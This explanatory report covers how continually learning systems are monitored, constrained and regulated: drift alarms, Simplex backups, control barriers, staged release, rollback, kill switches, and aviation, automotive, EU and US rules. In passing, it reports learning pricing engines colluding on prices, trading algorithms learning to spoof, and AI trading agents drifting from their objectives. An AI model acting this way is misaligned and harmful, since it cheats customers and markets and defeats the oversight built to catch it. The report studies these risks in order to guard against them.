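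| Prices in 200 stored situations, including shortages and emergencies | 5% from the approved prices on average, or 15% in any one situation | Pricing manager | Approve the new version or restore the old one |
| Share of proposed prices that exceed the shop's fixed limits | Twice the normal share in any week | Pricing manager | Pause learning and review recent updates |
| Share of 20 randomly chosen prices a day that a reviewer cannot justify | Clearly more than 5 percentage points above normal, with a 5% lifetime chance of a false alarm | Head of pricing | Restore the approved version |
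| Profit at randomly chosen trial prices | 3% more than at the engine's usual price over eight weeks | Pricing analyst | Correct the estimate of demand |
| Profit margins on products with only one or two rival sellers | 10% above the approved level for four weeks | Compliance officer | Order a forced-deviation audit |

The CUSUM threshold is 9.5 instead of the usual 5 because the shop runs 500 tests at once. At 5, the shop would get about one false alarm a day. At 9.5, it would get about one every 12 weeks if the products' prices vary independently, but the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation would rise from ten days to 19. That seems reasonable for lamps, because nine more days at a slightly wrong price would cost each customer little. For a few essential products, such as medicines, the shop could keep the lower threshold and accept the extra investigations.

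Suppose the alarm goes off because the live engine now charges 60p more for a desk lamp than the frozen copy would. The analyst first checks the sales records and finds no fault. If the trial prices show that customers will pay the extra 60p, the engine may have learned something useful about demand. But customers may be paying more only because the one rival seller has also raised its price, and the trial would not reveal this. The analyst should pass the case to the compliance officer before anyone approves the higher price.

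Someone will eventually want to stop repeated alarms by making the current engine the new baseline. The plan should reserve that decision for the pricing manager and require a written reason. The shop should also keep the original frozen copy and keep comparing the current engine with it on the stored situations, since small approved changes can add up to a large one.

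## How can a learning system be kept within safe limits?

When a learning system can cause harm before a person can respond, engineers can let it keep learning but put a fixed limit on what it can do, and build and check that limit separately from the learning system. A robot arm, for example, can crush a hand before anyone reads a drift alarm. A pricing analyst can take a working day to investigate the same kind of alarm, because a slightly wrong price does little damage in a day.

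In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) give the example of a car that uses AI for smooth cruise control, while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. If the AI performs badly, the rules are triggered more often, which makes the car less reliable but not necessarily less safe. The safety argument covers only the radar and the rules, so in their view it doesn't really matter whether the AI keeps learning.

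Many machines have no separate safety system, so an existing controller may have to act as the backup for a new learned one. In that case, Winther and Fredriksen require evidence that a monitor will detect trouble and hand over control in time, that the old controller can avoid danger from that point, and that neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. The approach works only if danger develops slowly enough for the switch to happen first.

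Learning can change how often the system needs its backup. Suppose the monitor misses one dangerous approach in 10,000. If a frozen controller makes one such approach a month, the monitor will miss one about every 830 years. If a learning controller learns to work close to the limit because it is faster, and makes 100 such approaches a day, the monitor will miss one about every 100 days.

### The Simplex arrangement

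Engineers call the combination of an unproven controller, a trusted backup and a switching rule the Simplex architecture. It was originally used to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Zheng and colleagues say its purpose is to restrict what a learned controller may do, without trying to prove that the controller is safe.

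*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated rover that drives to a target between fixed obstacles, with a backup controller that can stop it. The rover's top speed, v, is 0.8 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by a = 1.6 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/(2a), or 20 cm, to stop from full speed. It must also stay 20 cm away from obstacles, with another 1 cm allowed for anything that sticks out between two sensors. At full speed, the backup can therefore stop the rover in time if the nearest obstacle is at least 41 cm away.

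The switching rule runs ten times a second:

1. The neural network proposes an acceleration.
2. The monitor simulates the next tenth of a second under that command.
3. If the rover would then be too close to an obstacle to stop in time, the backup takes over, brakes and steers away.
4. The network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away.

The gap between 41 and 81 cm stops control from passing rapidly back and forth. In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stayed off until a person switched it back on.

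Phan and colleagues also retrained the network during use. While the backup drives the rover, the network keeps proposing commands that are not carried out, and a simulator predicts where each would have led. The network receives a large penalty for any command that the backup could not have recovered from. Its weights change only while the backup is in control, but nobody tests the new weights before the network drives again.

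The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, which allowed about 71,000 updates to the network. The researchers then tested the network without its backup from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it made an unrecoverable move in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it made an unrecoverable move in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Another 3 million samples of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover encountered. However, the obstacles were the same in training and testing, and an unrecoverable move in 8 of 1,000 runs is still a good reason to keep the backup.

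The guarantee holds only if the sensors and brakes work as assumed. The monitor needs accurate measurements of the rover's speed and its distance from every obstacle. If wear halved the braking power, the rover would need 40 cm to stop from full speed, so a switch at 41 cm would leave it 1 cm from the obstacle. The backup therefore needs its own regular tests, even though it never learns.

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar arrangement for real robots, tested on a four-legged one. The backup keeps computing commands even when it is not in control, so one is ready when the robot is in danger. Once the backup takes over, it keeps control for a set period to bring the robot well away from the limit.

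In one design, a learned controller adds its command to that of a fixed controller, and designers can cap the size of the learned command. If a robot arm's fixed controller calls for 10 newtons of grip and the learned controller can add or subtract at most 2 newtons, the combined command stays between 8 and 12 newtons whatever the arm learns. A lower cap makes the arm's behaviour easier to analyse but leaves less room for improvement.

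### A speed limit that depends on distance

Simplex replaces a dangerous command completely, whereas a control barrier changes it as little as possible. Suppose a robot moves towards a person. Let d be the distance between them, d₀ the minimum distance allowed, and h = d − d₀ the remaining margin. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink only at a rate proportional to its size. Since the margin shrinks at the closing speed v, this means

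v ≤ α(d − d₀)

With α at 1 per second and a minimum distance of 0.5 metres, the limit on closing speed is 1.0 metre per second at a distance of 1.5 metres and 0.2 metres per second at 0.7 metres. If the learned controller commands a closing speed of 0.6 metres per second at 0.7 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.2, but it leaves a command of 0.1 unchanged. A robot that always moves at the limit loses about 63 per cent of its remaining margin every second, so it keeps approaching the 0.5-metre minimum without crossing it.

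The robot must also be able to brake hard enough to follow the falling speed limit. Starting from 1.5 metres with α at 1, it has to slow by 1 metre a second every second. Setting α to 3 allows a speed of 3 metres a second at that distance but requires nine times as much braking.

Late sensor readings weaken the guarantee too. If a reading is 0.2 seconds old and the robot is closing at 1 metre a second, a person who seems to be 1.5 metres away is actually 1.3 metres away, where the closing speed limit is 0.8 metres a second. The person's own movement also matters. If someone 1 metre away walks towards the robot at 1.2 metres a second, and the closing speed must not exceed 0.5, the robot has to back away at 0.7 or faster. A robot that cannot do this has no safe command left. Designers therefore have to increase the minimum distance to allow for delay, braking and the fastest approach they expect.

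The speed limit is only as reliable as the sensor that detects people. If people are detected in camera images by a neural network that keeps learning in use, the limit is no longer fixed. If the sensor misses a person, the robot can move at full speed even though the formula and the brakes work perfectly.

Each method has drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that safety filters can make a machine chatter, or switch rapidly between commands. Simplex can confine a learned controller to a small range of conditions, because the controller is allowed to operate only where the backup can recover. Their design enlarges that range by choosing among several backups according to the situation. They report that it stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

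A machine can also stay within every local limit and still fail to complete its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime filters mostly check for collisions and similar immediate dangers. It proposes that they also check whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's remaining budget to finish the mission.

### Limits on prices, orders and trades

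Shops, warehouses and trading firms can set similar limits on their systems. These limits are easy to enforce, because a simple program can check a price or an order before it takes effect, but they do not prevent some important harms.

| System | Fixed limits | Backup | Harm that can occur within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing engine | Price floor and ceiling, maximum daily change | An approved price list | Rival sellers keep prices high |
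| Ordering system | Minimum and maximum order, cap on total stock | A simple ordering formula | Permitted orders swing up and down, and suppliers overreact |
| Trading algorithm | Order size, position (the amount held) and daily loss | A program that cancels orders and reduces the position | Small fake orders mislead other traders |

In the simulated market used to study collusion, the competitive price was about £1.47 and the monopoly price about £1.93. A price ceiling of £2.50 would have no effect on collusion. A ceiling of £1.70 would help customers, but both sellers could still charge £1.70. Only a ceiling at or below the competitive price would rule out collusion, and in a real market nobody knows that price exactly, and it changes with costs and demand.

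A price floor could protect collusion. If two sellers charge £1.93, one might gain customers by cutting its price to £1.62, but a floor of £1.70 would prevent that. A price alone does not show whether sellers are colluding, in the way that a robot's distance from a person shows whether it is too close, because £1.80 may be competitive in one market and collusive in another. Price limits are still useful against extreme errors and emergency overcharging, but detecting collusion requires evidence of how rivals respond to each other.

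An ordering system can get around a limit on order size by placing more orders. If the cap is 300 cases, ten orders of 300 would still overfill a warehouse that holds 2,000. A cap on total stock, including goods on the way, would prevent this. Any fixed cap can also cause a shortage when real demand jumps, so a person, but not the learning system, should be able to raise it quickly.

A daily loss limit restricts what one trading firm can lose, but its effect on the market depends on what happens when the firm reaches it. If several funds must sell everything after a 3 per cent fall, their limits work like the matching sale triggers described earlier. Blocking new purchases and gradually reducing the position puts less pressure on the market, though the firm may lose more in the meantime.

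### Exploration within known limits

An engineer can also limit the actions a system may try as it learns. SafeOpt, a method from 2015, starts with a safe action and then tries only those it can infer are safe from earlier results. Suppose a robotic arm is learning how firmly to grip a jar, and a sensor measures the stress on the jar, which must stay below 100 units. The engineer knows that each extra newton of grip adds less than 10 units. A grip of 10 newtons produces a stress of 60, so 14 newtons must be safe too. If the arm tries 14 and the sensor measures 80, the arm can try 16. If that produces 90, it can try 17.

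The full method also allows for noisy measurements by using cautious estimates. A trial can still break a jar if the engineer is wrong about the 10 units. For example, if the stress on a flawed jar rose by 25 units per newton above 14 newtons, it would reach 130 at 16 newtons. The method can also miss a better grip if the arm could reach it only by trying unsafe grips. In 2016 researchers in Zurich and Toronto used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadcopter, starting from settings that were safe but performed poorly.

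A controller trained with its dangerous actions blocked can come to depend on the blocking. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum for a million steps, using two learning algorithms. In one version, a backup controller replaced every unrecoverable action with its own, and the learning controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the backup brought the run to a safe end, and the learning controller learned from its own bad action and a penalty.

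The researchers then tested each controller alone from 1,000 starting points. Those that had learned from replacements made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average, because they had never learned what was wrong with their own choices. Those that had received penalties made no such moves and balanced the pendulum for the full 500 steps.

Other researchers do train the learner on the backup's actions. Cao and colleagues substitute them for the learner's unsafe actions in its training records, and *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes them as preferable because they require no simulation. The networks in that paper keep the samples from their original training, while the pendulum controllers learned from scratch. This may explain part of the difference. An operator can settle the question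 for a particular system by testing the learner alone in a simulator, as Phan and colleagues did.

### Testing an update before accepting it

A shop can require strong evidence that a new version is better before releasing it. Suppose the current pricing engine earns £80 a day, and a new version averages £84 over 25 trial days, with a standard deviation of £20. A cautious estimate of the new version's true average, its 95 per cent lower bound, is

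84 − 1.645 × 20/√25 = £77.42

This bound is below £80, so the shop keeps the old version. If the average is still £84 after 100 days, the bound rises to £80.71 and the shop can accept the new version. This rule is less likely to allow a series of small declines than one that tolerates a small loss at every update, but it also delays improvements. The £80 is also an estimate, so a more careful test would allow for error in both figures.

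The shop may be able to use old records instead of a trial. Suppose the current engine charges £22 on a random tenth of days and £20 on the rest, while the new one would charge £22 on half. To estimate the new engine's results, the shop counts each £22 day in the records 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each £20 day 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, times. Because half of the estimate depends on a tenth of the days, the estimate is much less precise than one from a direct trial. If the old engine never charged £22, its records cannot show what would happen at that price.

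An update can also improve one measure while making another worse. After the first 20,000 updates, the rover's network made an unrecoverable move in 79 runs, down from 100. But it ran out of time in 49 runs, up from 35, and its average score fell. The updated network would still have passed an acceptance test that counted only unrecoverable moves.

### Shadow mode and staged release

In shadow mode, a new version makes decisions that are not carried out, while the approved version stays in control. A shop can use this to catch an implausible price, such as £400 for a lamp, but it can't learn how customers or rivals would react to a more plausible one. The rover avoided part of this problem because its simulator could predict where each command would lead, but few shops can simulate their customers as well.

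A staged release exposes a small part of the business to a new version. Suppose a factory installs an update on five of its 500 robot arms, and each arm grips a jar every ten seconds. In an eight-hour shift the five arms make 14,400 grips. If the update doubles the breakage rate from one jar in 1,000 to two, they break about 29 jars instead of 14. A rule that restores the old version after 24 breakages would detect the doubled rate about 84 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time. The update would break about 14 extra jars in that shift, compared with 1,440 if every arm had received it.

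This trial would almost certainly miss a fault that injures someone once in ten million grips, because the chance of such an injury in 14,400 grips is about one in 700. A small release can also miss harms that appear only at full scale. A trading algorithm that handles 1 per cent of a firm's orders hardly moves the price, and rivals may not react when a shop changes only a few prices. Running two versions at the same time can also create faults, as it did at Knight Capital.

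### Smaller updates and rollback

Limiting the size of each update can prevent swings like those of the worn robot arm, whose grip alternated between 10 and 30 newtons when it needed 20. If each update can change the gain by at most 0.5, the gain rises from 1 to 1.5 to 2, and the force rises from 10 to 15 to 20 newtons and stays there.

Small changes can add up to a large one. Twenty increases of 0.5 would raise the arm's gain from 1 to 11, so the gain itself also needs a limit. For a neural network, limiting the change in behaviour, measured on stored test cases, is more useful than limiting the change in weights, which is a poor guide to behaviour.

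Rollback returns the system to an earlier approved version, but restoring the weights may not be enough. The rover's network learned from a pool of up to a million stored samples. If an operator restored its old weights but left misleading samples in the pool, the network could relearn the same mistake in the next round of training. The operator has to save the training data, memory, learning settings and software along with the weights, and remove whatever caused the problem before turning learning back on.

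Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't undo what the system has already done. Excess stock bought by an ordering system stays in the warehouse, and rivals may keep charging the high prices they learned to charge. The earlier version may also no longer suit current conditions, so operators should test it on recent data from time to time, before they need it in an emergency.

### Proposals to stop trading across a market

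A kill switch stops a system when its other limits have failed, and some rules already require trading firms to have one. In a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, Breeden raised the possibility of a similar control for a whole market. She warned that AI agents could make a market fall worse if they reacted to the same triggers in the same way, especially if they had drifted from their original objectives.

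Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move. She raised this as a question for simulations to explore, along with whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

BIS's Project Logos will use simulations to compare portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more alike. It is also meant to examine how reactions grow under stress and which interventions change the agents' behaviour. Because the project concerns how managers divide up a portfolio, its findings may not apply to firms that trade within milliseconds.

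In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and pointed to its testing of AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In September its governor, Andrew Bailey, expected that formal regulation might emerge over time, but wrote that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first", according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*.

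An intervention is credible only if it reaches every part of the system. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, made this point about a British proposal for emergency powers to shut down data centres. Closing one data centre may not stop a program that runs across several. Similarly, switching off a trading firm's computer may leave its earlier orders open at an exchange, so the shutdown procedure also has to cancel them.

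### When stopping causes harm

Halting a market can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading when the market fell 5 per cent and ended trading for the day when it fell 7 per cent. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker after it closed the market on two of its first four trading days. The regulator thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt. The episode did not involve learning algorithms, but such an algorithm could learn to sell early for the same reason.

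Shutting down one firm's trading system can hurt others. Suppose a market maker's system offers to buy 5,000 shares at £9.99 each, and the next-best offer is £9.90. If the system shuts down, a pension fund that has to sell 5,000 shares receives £450 less. The market maker may also be left holding shares that no program is managing. If many market makers' systems shut down together, sellers may find no buyers at a reasonable price.

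Phan and colleagues encountered a harder version of this problem with a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The most its backup can do is switch off the pump, but insulin already in the body keeps lowering blood sugar. The backup therefore has to take over before any dose that could push blood sugar below the safe minimum of 4 millimoles per litre even if the pump is then switched off.

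In the first 400 of 10,000 simulated runs, the artificial pancreas needed its backup 250 times, but it never needed the backup again after retraining. The researchers had deliberately undertrained the first controller, and the system always predicted the patient's response using the same kind of simulation it was tested in. With a real patient, a wrong prediction could make the backup act too late.

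A safe stopping state is one the system can reach from its current situation and remain in safely until people arrive. The system must be able to reach it without relying on the part that has failed.

| System | Possible effect of an abrupt stop | Safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | It falls on someone | Crouch, then cut power to the motors |
| Market maker | Sellers lose a buyer | Cancel risky orders, then reduce the position with a simple program |
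| Ordering system | Shelves run empty days later | Switch to a fixed ordering formula |
| Pricing engine | An emergency price stays in force | Return to an approved price list |

The right stopping state can also depend on the situation. A robot arm's gripper should stay closed if it is holding a glass jar over a worker, but open if it has trapped the worker's hand. The walking robot needs enough battery power to crouch and a separate controller that can make it crouch.

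Operators have to retest the stop function as the system learns. If a robot learns to move twice as fast, it needs four times the distance to brake, so a stop that worked on the approved version may no longer work. A speed limit that the robot cannot change keeps the original stopping distance valid, as long as the brakes have not worn.

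## What do current rules require when a system changes itself?

Most safety rules assume that a manufacturer finishes a product, shows that it is safe and then sells it. A robot arm that changes its controller after every grip is never finished. Some regulators approve only fixed versions, some agree in advance which changes a system may make, and others supervise the system while it operates. The approach depends mostly on the industry, so an autopilot and a trading algorithm that learned in the same way would face very different rules.

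### Aircraft and cars

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes between learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, and learning AI, which changes in operation. A manufacturer may record flight data and train a new version of a learned system, but each version has to go through safety assurance before anyone uses it. The agency accepts that nobody could qualify every version of a learning system, so the safety argument would have to cover the learning process itself or rely on protections in the environment where the system operates.

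In its roadmap, the FAA treats AI that keeps learning after deployment as a research topic. It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification, which would make a system requalify at intervals. The roadmap is a plan and doesn't formally ban anything, but manufacturers have no established way to certify a learning system.

This distinction does not always match the risk. Neural-Fly, the drone controller that adjusts only a few numbers in flight, would probably count as learning AI, even though its designers could prove a limit on its tracking error. A large frozen network with no such proof would count as learned AI.

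The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine-learning applications that assist people or work alongside them. The guidance covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but not online learning. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications to match the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

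For cars, a UN forum approved the first global rules on fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One of the two instruments it approved is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) still listed it as a draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object. The other is a global technical regulation, which takes effect in a country only after that country adopts it through its own procedures. The United States belongs to the agreement behind the global technical regulation, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that cannot adopt the text must give its reasons in writing.

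GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the global technical regulation would require of manufacturers: a safety management system, testing in simulation and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release. These requirements don't settle whether a car may learn while people are using it.

A nonbinding working document on AI in vehicles is clearer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, the document describes regulated safety systems as not training while vehicles are in use. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate again and install through the controlled software-update process in UN Regulation No. 156.

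Learning in individual cars would undermine the usual method of approval, in which an authority tests a few examples of a model and approves every car built to the same design. If 10,000 cars each learned from their own journeys, one approval would soon cover 10,000 different controllers. Officials had named this as an open issue by early 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A UN group on AI is still working on it. The group's April 2026 draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says current provisions may need review to deal with testing and updating AI. The group plans to submit the finished document in June 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

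The Netherlands has proposed a different approach for the group's October 2026 meeting. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposal would regulate a manufacturer's processes for handling data, testing models, controlling changes and monitoring cars on the road. The manufacturer would not need a new approval for each model update.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, has criticised similar process rules in the global technical regulation. It argues that they set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of the people applying them. Its members have an interest in avoiding the paperwork, but the criticism is fair for systems that change often. A company can follow a sound procedure and still release a bad update, and if the update needs no new approval, the regulator would have to find the problem through monitoring.

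### Changes agreed in advance

The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning, under two main conditions. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, which it describes as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to address any that remain. A credit-scoring system, for example, gets no data on whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If it wrongly rejects most applicants from one district, it will have little repayment data from that district to correct the mistake.

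Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. Changes that the provider predetermined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model updates its weights every minute. The provider's documentation might allow the weights to change as long as the model uses the same inputs, keeps its overall error below 8 per cent, and keeps the difference in error between groups below 2 percentage points. Thousands of updates within those limits would need no new assessment. A provider that wrote only "the weights may change" would have a weak case for avoiding a new assessment, because the Act also requires a description of the changes in performance and the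 technical measures that keep the system compliant.

For credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree that 8 per cent is a sensible limit. Amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including this assessment, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

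Most trading, retail pricing and stock-ordering systems are outside the high-risk list. The list includes credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and decisions about hiring, managing and dismissing workers. If Luna, the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, had worked in the EU, the Act could have covered its dismissal of an employee but not its candle orders. A shop's pricing engine must still comply with consumer and competition law, and in some places with newer laws on shared pricing software.

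The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the idea of pre-approved changes further than any other regulator. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it seeks authorisation for a medical device. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe each planned change, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

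A plan for software that detects skin cancer might allow retraining every quarter on images from new cameras, provided that each version finds at least 90 per cent of the cancers in a fixed test set. Versions that meet this threshold could go straight to hospitals. Using the software to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan and require a new application.

The FDA's guidance allows plans to include automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals, but each change has to pass the tests in the plan. If those tests take an hour, the device can adopt at most 24 new versions a day, even if it could update its parameters more often. In practice, this turns online learning into very frequent scheduled retraining.

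American law also blocks one route to bio-creep, the gradual decline that can result from comparing each version with the one before it. A company can often market a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the company must compare its own device with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. This rule does not stop the existing device from slowly getting worse, so the plan's tests also need a fixed standard.

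### Trading algorithms

EU law regulates trading algorithms mainly through duties on the firms that run them. Under the MiFID II directive and a 2017 regulation, a firm must test an algorithm before using it or substantially updating it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. It must also have a kill function that can cancel all its open orders at once, and assess and validate its systems every year.

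The rules do not define a substantial update. A model that changes its parameters every minute would make 510 updates in an 8.5-hour trading day, and no manager could review them all. A firm might therefore treat the learning method as the algorithm and test how it behaves across a range of markets. A substantial update would then mean a change to the model's inputs, reward, permitted actions or limits.

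That reading is practical, but it would miss an algorithm that learned to spoof, because the algorithm's inputs, reward and permitted actions could all stay the same while its behaviour changed. A firm could catch such a change by also setting thresholds for behaviour. For example, if the algorithm normally cancels 60 per cent of its orders within a second, a rise to 80 per cent could count as a substantial update and require retesting.

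Record-keeping raises a similar problem. A firm must record when each material change to its trading software happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. If the algorithm changed itself, nobody made the change in the ordinary sense. The firm could name the person who authorised the learning and its limits, but that person may not know what the algorithm has learned since.

The US market access rule applies to orders, so applying it doesn't require deciding what counts as a change to a system. A broker that gives traders access to an exchange must have controls that block orders above set credit limits and orders that look like errors in price or size. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. A check on order size works equally well whether or not the model that sent the order is still learning, but it would do little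 to stop spoofing. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, when Knight Capital paid $12 million over losses that followed a faulty software installation.

US banks also have guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from a wrong or misused model. In April 2026, regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a revised version. Under the guidance, banks should validate important models, monitor their results and reassess a model when it changes materially. If a model learns every minute, the bank has to judge for itself when small changes have added up to a material one. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It is written for banks, so many hedge funds and independent trading firms have no equivalent.

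### Robots that evolve in use

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour". When assessing risks, the manufacturer must consider how the machine's behaviour is meant to develop. Whatever the machine learns, it must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

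A learning controller that operates within a fixed safety limit, such as a packing robot with a separate speed limiter, could meet these requirements. The manufacturer would also have to identify excessive grip as a hazard and set a force limit, because an arm can follow the movement-space rule by staying in its permitted area and still crush a hand.

Stricter rules apply when machine learning performs the safety function itself. If the robot stops because a self-evolving network detects a person, an independent body must assess that part before sale. The regulation does not define "self-evolving" precisely. The term could cover only systems that change in use, or it could also cover networks that no longer change after release, because their behaviour came from machine learning and not from a programmer. The broader reading would send many more products for independent assessment.

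The 2026 amendments to the AI Act reduced its overlap with machinery law. That should save manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it makes the wording of the Machinery Regulation more important.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, covers matters such as emergency stops, safe speeds and the distance between robots and people. It has no detailed procedure for approving a safety function that changes its own parameters. Using the standard, a manufacturer can more easily show that a fixed speed limiter works than that a person detector will still work after a year of learning.

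### Who has to prove what after an accident

A new EU directive on product liability applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect came from software under the manufacturer's control. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

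The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. A manufacturer whose product was safe can therefore lose the case because its records are missing. The directive covers injury and damage to consumers' property, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a customer who overpaid for a lamp or an investor who lost money to a trading algorithm.

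An accident involving a learning system may raise different questions for each company involved:

| Company | What it may need to show | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The approved version was safe, and learning stayed within tested limits | Test results, learning settings, limits, and every version of the parameters |
| Operator | It used and maintained the system properly, and acted on warnings | Repairs, resets, alarms, overrides and reported near misses |
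| Data supplier | The data matched the agreed specification when it delivered them | Time-stamped copies, quality checks and later corrections |

The law can place most of this burden on one company, as EU rules on automated parking do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres an hour, sometimes with help from sensors in the car park. The manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting the requirements, even if other companies help to run the system. If a faulty car-park sensor sends false data, the manufacturer is still responsible to the regulator for compliance, though it may be able to recover its losses from the sensor's supplier. The operating manual must also include a process for assessing planned changes to the conditions in which the cars park.

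Recording a system's decisions may not be enough to explain them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that self-driving cars must be able to record safety-relevant data about their performance. After an accident involving a car that kept learning, an investigator would also need the parameters the car had at the time.

Saving every version of a small controller takes little storage. A controller with 1,000 parameters of four bytes each needs 4 kilobytes per version, or about 11.5 megabytes a day if it updates every ten seconds over an eight-hour shift. A model with 5 billion parameters of two bytes each needs 10 gigabytes per version, or 14.4 terabytes a day if it updates every minute. Its operator could instead save one version a day, along with all the data the model learned from and the random numbers used in training,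 and recreate the versions in between. This works only if the training software gives exactly the same result each time, which the operator should check before an accident.

The legal minimum for keeping records can also be too short:

| Rule | What the company must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Data on decisions by software that performs safety functions | One year |
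| EU Machinery Regulation | A log of safety software versions | Five years |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | High-frequency traders' orders | Five years |

Under the liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, its cause and who is responsible, but usually no later than ten years after the product was sold. A company that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence it needed to defend itself. The packing robot's learned grip might have no log, because the Machinery Regulation requires logs only for software that performs a safety function.

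### Stricter rules and outdated systems

The argument for stricter rules is that continued learning often endangers people who do not benefit from it. A faster robot, for example, benefits the factory but endangers the worker beside it. Rules that apply only to substantial changes also do not cover small updates that add up to a large one.

Strict rules can also delay the repair of a known fault. Suppose a fault in a fleet of 1,000 self-driving cars causes 100 minor collisions a year, and the company has an update that fixes it. If approval takes six months, the delay allows about 50 collisions that the update would have prevented. The delay is justified only if the approval process prevents at least as much harm by catching bad updates. If one update in 20 would otherwise cause 2,000 similar collisions before anyone noticed, a reliable check would prevent an average of 100 collisions per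 update, which is more than the delay allows. If only one in 100 were that harmful, the average would fall to 20, and the delay would do more harm than the check prevents.

The FAA recognises part of this problem. It notes in its roadmap that data from aircraft in service can reveal faults quickly, but that the need to assure each update limits how often a manufacturer can release one. The agency wants methods proportionate to the risk, and plans to gain experience with small drones and experimental aircraft before it considers more critical uses.

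Strict approval is therefore most justified for systems that can kill someone before anybody notices a change. For a lamp shop's pricing engine, approving every update would cost more than most of the errors it caught, and a duty to keep versions and investigate complaints would probably protect customers better. Even for robots and cars, regulators could shorten the delay by varying the evidence they require with the effect of the update. A manufacturer that lowers a robot's maximum speed, or restores a version that has already passed its tests, should usually need less evidence than one that lets the robot move faster. The manufacturer would still have to check that the change created no new danger, such as a car braking so cautiously that other drivers run into it.
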